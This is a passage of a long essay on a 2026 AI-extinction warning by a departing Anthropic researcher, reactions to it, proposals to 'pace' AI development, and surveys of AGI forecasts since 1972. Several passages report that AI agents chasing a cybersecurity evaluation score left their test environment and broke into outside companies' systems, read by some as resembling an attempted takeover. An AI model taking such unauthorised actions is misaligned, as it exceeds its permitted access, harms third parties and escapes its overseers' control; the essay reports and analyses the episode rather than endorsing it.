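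Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his most widely repeated line, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press told him privately that they were afraid. He did not say how likely he or they thought extinction was.

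Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right about what they believed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10 per cent. He added that the risk from present models was low, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Hubinger's ten years run to 2036 and Coxon's decade ends in 2030, but people soon confused the two. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, wrote that Hubinger had put the chance of extinction "this decade" at over 10 per cent. At a constant yearly risk, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would be a little over 4 per cent by the end of 2030.

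Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable models, also agreed, writing in a personal capacity (LBC, *'They're gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He said extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, but gave no probability. He also said senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

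These replies are good evidence that some senior people at Anthropic sincerely hold the belief Coxon described, but much weaker evidence that it is true. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had produced no emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring warning signs, so regulators had nothing to act on. She also said he proposed no new legislation. That is a little unfair, because his thread suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", though he didn't say who would impose it or for how long.

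In interviews afterwards, collected in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon was milder about the present and more alarming about the near future. He told CNN that there was currently no risk of extinction, because today's models could damage infrastructure but could not outsmart humanity. He feared an intelligence explosion. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that the world was heading towards some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. That is earlier than the end of the decade, but it is a date for a different event, since people could lose control of AI years before it killed anyone, or without it ever doing so.

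### Why this post spread

Coxon's thread had more than 90 million views within a day and 171 million by the middle of the month. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026) collected the earlier figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and pointed out that people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

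Part of the explanation is ordinary publicity. Coxon said he had drafted the thread in advance and revised it several times with a friend, hoping it would go slightly viral, and he asked about ten people to share it. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. Hubinger, a manager still at the company, then replied that he agreed with Coxon, which gave reporters a second story.

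Public attitudes to the AI industry had also changed. In July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, so readers had a recent example of what losing control might look like. Many were already angry with the industry for other reasons. By September, at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills. When Hinton left Google in 2023, most people were still marvelling at ChatGPT and did not have these grievances.

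Politicians reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Lichtenberg also considered a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. This can happen with true claims as easily as with false ones, so readers can't tell from the 171 million views whether Coxon was right, or from Sharma's small audience in February whether Sharma was.

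### The historical reply

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October essay for *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball called the claims of Coxon and Hubinger "nothing new". He mentioned Bostrom's book, Stephen Hawking's regular prophecies, and Soares and Yudkowsky's book from the previous year, and asked why a junior researcher's posts had made such an impression. He thought they might have been the last straw for people already uneasy about AI. But he mostly blamed the industry, which he said had been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and journalists, for assuming that the technology's makers must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only reply "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton said on the programme that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

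Ball is right that journalists should have asked more about where the numbers came from. Skill at pretraining does not make someone an authority on how a superintelligence would behave. Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The industry took up an old warning and gave it a larger audience. None of the earlier writers Ball mentioned had an AI product to sell, which counts against the charge in his essay that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity.

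A columnist at the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie went further back, to 1940s newspapers that called computers a monster, and then to Turing. According to the column, Turing predicted a machine takeover and "laughed it off" with his remark about pigs and rats. Turing's scripts do not support this ironic reading, which appears here again. The column then turned to two later scares. In 1986 Eric Drexler imagined tiny self-copying machines that consume all life on Earth, known as "grey goo", and by 2004 he regretted the term. "Frankenfood", a word for genetically modified crops, came from an English professor's 1992 letter to *The New York Times* and led to a decade of trade disputes. The columnist cited the social scientist George Gaskell, who found that the amount of press coverage predicted public fear better than the risk did.

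Gaskell's finding is a good reason to distrust the size of a panic. The comparison with grey goo does less to support the column's case, because specialists played down that fear. Britain's Royal Society investigated the idea and concluded that it was too distant for regulators to worry about, and a Cambridge professor of nanotechnology compared its prospects to those of time travel. In 2026, by contrast, some of the best-known specialists were among the most alarmed, and the columnist conceded that warnings from "AI's own architects" were "a genuinely new development worth watching".

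An earlier column on TechCentral.ie accepted that AI might destroy humanity but said the people who rushed to build it would be to blame. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times agreed that people should watch the humans and not the machines, but he used the point to deny that AI was about to kill anyone. He quoted Vermeer, the RAND researcher who calls such forecasts prophecies, and argued that the systems that had supposedly gone rogue were still under their handlers' control. OpenAI had switched off safeguards before the July break-in to see what its agents would do without them. In other cases, Hiltzik thought, managers seemed to have left the systems running unattended.

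This corrects the more excitable headlines, but it isn't much comfort. Coxon also blamed people, complaining that two companies were behaving irresponsibly. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner without rebelling. If skilled engineers running a test could fail to contain agents that posed no threat to humanity, they might make the same mistake with more capable ones.

### What was old and what was new

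Most of Coxon's argument was old. The mechanism he feared came from Good and from Bostrom's book. The probabilities were familiar too. Hinton had for some time put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Musk had gone as high as 20 per cent, as Axios pointed out when people accused Hubinger of inventing a scare. Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that things had a 25 per cent chance of going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. Coxon's complaint about a race repeated the language of the 2023 pause letter.

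Others thought the situation had changed, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who revised his view. Several facts in 2026 had no counterpart in the earlier episodes, and they support different parts of the warning.

One difference in 2026 was who gave the warning. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to leave, and in 2014 the warning came mainly from a philosopher. By 2026 serving managers were giving it about the systems their own company was building. This makes it hard to dismiss the warning as ignorance of the technology, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the managers may have believed the warning before they worked on the technology. Ben Goertzel (2026) reported in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he joined either company. Goertzel, himself an AI researcher,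 thought Coxon was sincere. But if Goertzel is right about the order of events, many readers were wrong to think that Coxon became afraid because of what he saw at work.

In July, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into outside companies, which nobody had asked them to do. Philosophers had argued for years that a system might take unauthorised steps towards an ordinary goal, and engineers had now watched it happen on real networks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to talk of escape and scheming, and blamed "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

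Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, read the same event very differently in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He said the incident had unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, but without two main escalations: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. Showing that agents would take those two steps is a large part of the case that AI could cause extinction. The July incident is therefore strong evidence that agents will break rules to reach a goal, but only weak evidence that more capable agents would turn on people.

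The pace of research was also new. For sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had a machine that could do much of the work of designing a better one. AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse results for the companies that build them. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* noted that no system had yet developed its own successor without people, and that it was not inevitable that one would. Hubinger said that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. This suggests that less time is left than people thought, but it doesn't show what a superintelligence would do.

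The companies had also begun to pause work on their own systems, at least briefly, which none had done after the 2023 letter. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the July break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A company that stops to repair its security has accepted that its product can do things its engineers neither want nor foresee, though not that the product might end the world.

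### The calls to slow down

On 28 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its main request, that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and both companies endorsed the statement.

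Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, but were not yet asking for a slowdown. The 2023 letter had demanded far more but left open how anyone would verify a pause, a gap the 2026 statement addressed. To enforce a slowdown, a government must be able to see who is training what. Building that ability takes time, so it makes sense to begin before deciding whether to use it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called the statement the most important open letter in years and said that it raised his hopes of survival.

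On the weekend after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he expected progress still to seem fast. He had said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the July break-in had shown how agents could go beyond their assigned task (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

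His plan had three stages:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law got in the way.
3. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

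Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. The first step is the easiest because a company can take it alone and carry on building. paddo described the result as a plan to keep building, which is accurate because Amodei explicitly rejected a halt.

Whether this would be enough depends on how long alignment takes. Amodei believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are so useful for studying what goes wrong. MIRI agrees with him about the danger but thinks alignment could easily need several generations of work, in which case an extra two years would make almost no difference.

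The two governments that mattered most were unreceptive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. He had encouraged that suspicion by also calling for tighter limits on the chips China can buy. Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the plan probably would not happen. Vinge had predicted this difficulty in 1993.

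### Whether doom sells

Coxon expected to be accused of seeking publicity and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising. He reasoned that investors who have put enormous sums into AI need to believe it is extraordinarily powerful, and that a warning that it could kill everyone makes it sound that powerful. People will also assume that such an AI can do routine office work. He pointed out that the 2023 pause letter used similar language and that hundreds of billions of dollars in further investment followed.

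Reuters and the *Financial Times* had seen a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Hiltzik called this "doom-bragging". He suggested that the company might be boasting, or drawing attention away from an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. He also suggested that lawyers might have thought it prudent to mention a danger the chief executive had discussed in public. This last explanation is probably the best, because companies use a prospectus to list whatever might later give shareholders a reason to sue.

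Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reported that Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested, so a higher share price would earn him nothing. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, so the charge of a financial motive fits them better. Still, a share sale in 2026 cannot explain a much older belief, though it could help explain why a company lets its staff express it.

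If the warning was advertising, it also worked badly, since proposals to ban the product followed. Serazio could answer that the real customers are investors and large companies, who may be impressed by warnings that frighten everyone else. His argument would then be hard to test, because he says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

Suspicion about competition has a firmer basis. Amodei wrote that people had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules to suit itself and burden its rivals. Two American companies were ahead of the rest in September, and a limit on the rate of progress could help keep them there. That is a reason for somebody other than the leading companies to write the limits, but it does not show that the limits are unnecessary.

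Goertzel made nearly the opposite accusation, that an organised movement had staged the resignation to damage the industry. Such a movement certainly spends money on publicity. In April, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported on an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for online creators, who had to devote 60 per cent of their posts to the effects of AI on society, from lost jobs to catastrophe. Coxon had well-connected friends and a carefully edited thread. This shows how the warning reached people, but not whether it was true, because campaigners for true causes also edit their posts and ask their friends to share them.

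### October to December

Polls that autumn found widespread fear of AI, but how much depended heavily on the question. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a September Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. When ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about particular dangers, only 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported. In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

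A person can be concerned about something without thinking it likely, so these results are compatible. They also fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people rate immediate harms as more likely. The polls can't show how much of the fear Coxon caused, because that would require answers to the same questions from before his post.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on 8 October that 64 per cent thought AI was moving too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. In the same poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax", relied instead on a document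 that technology executives signed at the White House in September, in which they promised to police themselves.

In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for AI legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. This is a useful correction to the way people quote P(doom). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a review published on 3 December, thezvi replied that Amodei had asserted, but not argued, that good conduct could make the risk very small. He also called the standards Anthropic hoped others would copy "woefully inadequate".

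Christiano's estimate, from three public lectures that month, was conditional in the same way. He thought an AI takeover would be about 50% likely if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped for better, but considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies and recommended slowing down immediately. A takeover need not kill everyone, so his figure is not directly comparable with Hubinger's.

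On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people's choices over the next year would have great consequences. He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. In *Superintelligence is arriving*, Raj (2026) set out Wang's reasoning that AI no longer lacked raw intelligence, only specialised know-how, infrastructure and experiments. Mathematicians had not yet confirmed the proof, so Wang was drawing a large conclusion from an uncertain result. Even a correct proof would not show that the remaining experiments could be done quickly, because experiments in biology or engineering can take years however clever the experimenter is.

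His post prompted further demands for action. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She said this "can't wait until 2027". Hinton had recently given Congress "maybe a year" to act.

Several of these warnings concern the near future. Amodei wrote in September that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months. Christiano thought that a swarm of AI models might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and Coxon feared that things could be out of control by the end of that year. All three said "could", and none attached a probability to the date. A quiet 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against their warnings, while a serious attack of the kind Amodei described would be strong evidence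 for them. It would be easier to hold the three to account if they had said how surprised they would be if nothing happened.

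## Has the forecast date kept receding? Surveys from 1972 to 2026

People who hear a new date for human-level AI often reply that it is twenty years away and always has been. We can check this with a series of dated forecasts. If the saying is true, the gap between when a forecast is made and the date it predicts stays at about twenty years, so the predicted date gets a year later every year. If forecasters keep to one date, the gap shrinks by a year each year. It shrinks faster than that only if they move the date earlier.

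Individual forecasts are a poor test of whether the date has kept receding. Good guessed 1978, then sixteen years away, and Vinge gave a range of twelve to thirty-seven years ahead, but neither man spoke for his field. Asking many researchers the same question is more useful, and the earliest known poll on human-level AI dates from 1972.

### Michie's poll

Donald Michie worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. His *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field. He warned that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting progress, so he could only record samples of opinion.

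In one question, respondents estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, their answers divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The median was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was further ahead than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys, although people remember the early researchers as absurdly optimistic.

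The fifty-year figure is rough. Only 63 people answered, and they seem to have had five options to choose from, so someone who expected human-level AI in thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty.

Michie also asked his respondents about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". A large minority therefore took the danger seriously in 1972, though most of the specialists thought it was decades away.

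In June 1972, Michie and other researchers met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of their work. They worried that city dwellers might come to depend on computer networks that nobody could fully understand or control, and they suggested procedures for auditing programs. Powell (2023), a historical study of the meeting, found that the participants predicted risks but put off acting on them until the technology was more capable. The participants said it was "too early" to speculate about the effects on society, a claim Powell considers disingenuous.

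### What people predicted in public

The idea that AI is always twenty years away comes in large part from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper used 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the named year if someone gave it a 50 per cent chance.

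Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the other 33. An even spread over 75 years would have put only 13 per cent in any ten-year span, so the predictions clearly clustered around twenty years. But two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside that range, and predictions often differed by fifty years.

Armstrong's method may have helped to create the cluster. Its midpoint rule can turn "within forty years" into a prediction of twenty. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that the method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, even though the speakers probably mean much the same thing. When AI Impacts instead recorded the year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, the median prediction moved from 2030 to 2037.

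Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They compared each predicted date with the year the predictor could expect to die. Sotala assumed everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older, according to the LessWrong post *AI timeline predictions*. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be. If the theory were right, older people would have predicted nearer dates.

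Another of Armstrong and Sotala's findings, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, came from a misread spreadsheet. The finding had suggested that knowing about AI didn't help people forecast it. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the error to a column that Armstrong and Sotala took to mean "this person is an expert". The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, so Good and Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

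Armstrong then broke the predictions down by occupation. Among AGI researchers, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among everyone else. He thought every group except the last still favoured this range. An even spread over 75 years would put 20 per cent of predictions there, so the other AI researchers favoured it only slightly. The saying fits AGI researchers and futurists much better than it fits the rest of the field.

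To find out whether the gap had stayed constant, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. People put AI about equally far ahead before and after 2000, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and its gap was only 0.13. This is the best evidence for the saying, although the median gap was about thirty years and most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

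The oldest predictions were more optimistic. All six from before 1980 had gaps shorter than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance one time in 64. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* also finds widespread over-optimism in the field's first years, and quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The seven AI researchers in the collection who spoke before 2000 had a median date of 1988. The sixteen who spoke later had a median of 2051, so the date receded by 63 years among these few people.

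People who volunteer a prediction tend to expect AI sooner than others in their field. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. Someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write an article about it than someone who expects it in eighty years. Michie's 63 respondents also outnumber the eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the original collection. People may simply have heard more from the researchers who said "twenty years" than from their colleagues.

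### The gap since 2016

AI Impacts has run its survey four times with nearly identical questions, so its results are the best test of whether the forecast date has receded. Respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, assuming that nothing disrupts scientific progress. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts averages the respondents' probabilities and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

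*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which was sent to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 responses (21 per cent). The second, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), drew on authors from the same two conferences that summer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports the third, which was conducted in October 2023 and covered six conferences and journals.

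The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10 per cent). They kept 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake.

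The table shows the results for HLMI and for a second question, about when machines could take over all occupations.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | Gap in years | 50% year for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

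Researchers in 2024 named 2042 as the date for HLMI. If the gap had stayed at 45 years, as in 2016, they would have named 2069. The gap shrank by 27 years in eight years, whereas it would have shrunk by only eight if they had kept to their original date. The date came forward by two years from 2016 to 2022. It moved twelve years closer between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five over the next fourteen months.

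Michie's poll allows a longer but looser comparison. Between 1972 and 2016 the forecast date moved from 2022 to 2061, or 39 years in 44, while the gap shrank from 50 years to 45. The date receded almost as fast as time passed, as in the saying, but the gap was nearer fifty years than twenty. If the true median in Michie's poll was 35 years, which its coarse answer options could have obscured, the date receded by 54 years in 44, faster than the saying implies. Since 2016 the date has moved earlier.

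A shrinking gap does not show that the new dates are right, because researchers may have overreacted to an impressive product. Their record on smaller forecasts is fairly good. The 2016 survey also asked about 32 milestones, such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked these forecasts and found that the researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late, usually by only a little. This record is a reason to trust forecasts a few years ahead, but it is weaker support for forecasts of HLMI, because beating people at individual tasks does not show how long AI will take to beat them at everything.

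### The same question in other words

In 2024, the forecast date for all occupations was 56 years later than the date for HLMI, although the two questions in the table should have nearly the same answer. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI.

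The organisers asked each respondent only one of the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. Portfolio reports that the reason for the large difference is unknown. People may think of isolated abilities when they read "task", and of everything a surgeon or priest does when they read "occupation". A headline writer could truthfully report from the same survey either that researchers expect machines to outdo people in 18 years or that they expect it in 74.

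The wording affects the dates more than the direction of the trend. The gap for all occupations shrank by 48 years between 2016 and 2024, but it first grew by 20 years between 2016 and 2022, as the forecast date moved 26 years later. Someone who saw only the 2016 and 2022 results could have correctly said that the date was receding faster than time was passing.

Comparing surveys with different definitions is riskier still. In about 2012 Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran a poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, that asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2040, about 28 years away, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Four years after that poll, AI Impacts asked about machines that could beat everyone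 at every task, and its figure was 2061. The 21-year difference need not mean that the forecast receded. The second standard is much harder to meet, so the second group could have agreed with the first and still named a later year.

With an easier definition, some researchers think the date has already passed. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent said such a system already existed, 24.3 per cent expected one within two years, and 19.4 per cent said three to five years. The median answer was therefore less than five years away. The sample was small and came from an online questionnaire, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But many people would accept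 this definition for AGI, and it gives a much shorter gap than HLMI does.

### Who answers

About one in ten of the people invited to take AI Impacts' 2024 survey replied. They may have been unusually interested in the subject, or unusually worried about it, and their answers don't show what the others think. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Another bias may run the other way. The organisers think they missed many researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names.

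The forecast date can differ by decades depending on who is surveyed. Only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) summarises another survey, in which two groups of experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061, while non-experts said 2039. When Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are senior researchers, about superintelligence, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, and the rest chose "more than 25 years" or "never".

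The change of sample may also explain part of the jump between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts expanded its survey from two conferences to six venues. It is unlikely to explain why the date came forward by five years in the 2024 survey, which also covered six venues.

### Forecasts that moved later or stayed far off

Some forecast dates have moved later. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and can revise their answers at any time, the median date for the first "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028, even though AI was progressing rapidly. AI Futures Project's medians also moved later in 2025 before moving earlier again. But a date that moves later still gets closer if it moves by less than the time that has passed. For the saying that AI is always twenty years away to hold on Metaculus, the median would have had to move at least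 eleven months later over those eleven months. It would also have to be about twenty years away, and in July it was only two.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular survey of computer scientists, economists and others, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whose forecasts are much later. In the spring of 2026 the median expert on the panel named 2050 for AGI, and the institute's superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, named 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a system better than professionals in the top tenth of every occupation that is not mainly physical. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 article, calls the institute's polling the best attempt its writers know of to forecast AI, because it asks for specific numbers and later checks them.

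Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute first asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80 per cent. On that assumption, the median forecast gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, and would think it more likely than not only by some later date. The usual headline, "experts expect AGI by 2050", leaves out the assumption.

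Even without that correction, the panel's gap is 24 years, six more than in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. The panel includes economists and other people who do not build AI, and the two surveys define their targets differently, so the wider gap does not show that experts changed their minds. The panel is better evidence that well-informed people still disagree by decades, since some people quoted in September 2026 thought AI might kill everyone before 2050.

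### The answers on extinction

AI Impacts has also asked researchers how likely a catastrophe is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that in 2016 they gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome the survey called "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Later surveys added a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier while the typical estimate of catastrophe hardly changed, so researchers were treating when such machines arrive and what they do as separate questions.

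Opinion probably shifted less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. In 2024, across the different versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so if that share had been 49 per cent, the median might well have been 5 per cent. The share in 2023 was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the version, so a fairly small shift in opinion could have doubled the median. The mean in 2024 was higher, at about 18 per cent, because a quarter of the researchers gave a chance of at least 25 per cent.

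These figures depend on who chose to reply. If those who ignored the invitation were half as likely as those who replied to see a risk of 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent, not 51. The question also covers disempowerment, so an answer of 10 per cent does not mean a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the survey's question. The 10% figure matches the human median for 2024, but it is hardly independent evidence, because developers train such models on text that includes human discussions of the same risk.

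A researcher can also see a substantial risk of catastrophe without thinking about it often. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Respondents were also divided on whether to slow down. Asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

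## Do past false alarms count against the present warning?

### The record of failed apocalypses

Many sceptics give less weight to surveys of AI researchers than to the fact that people have predicted for about a century that technology would destroy civilisation, and it has not. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, traced this history in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He found no popular fear of this kind before the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After 1918, politicians and pundits feared that the next war would end civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear weapons, overpopulation, pollution and exhausted resources, and global warming.

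In Landau-Taylor's account, each fear went through much the same stages:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound.
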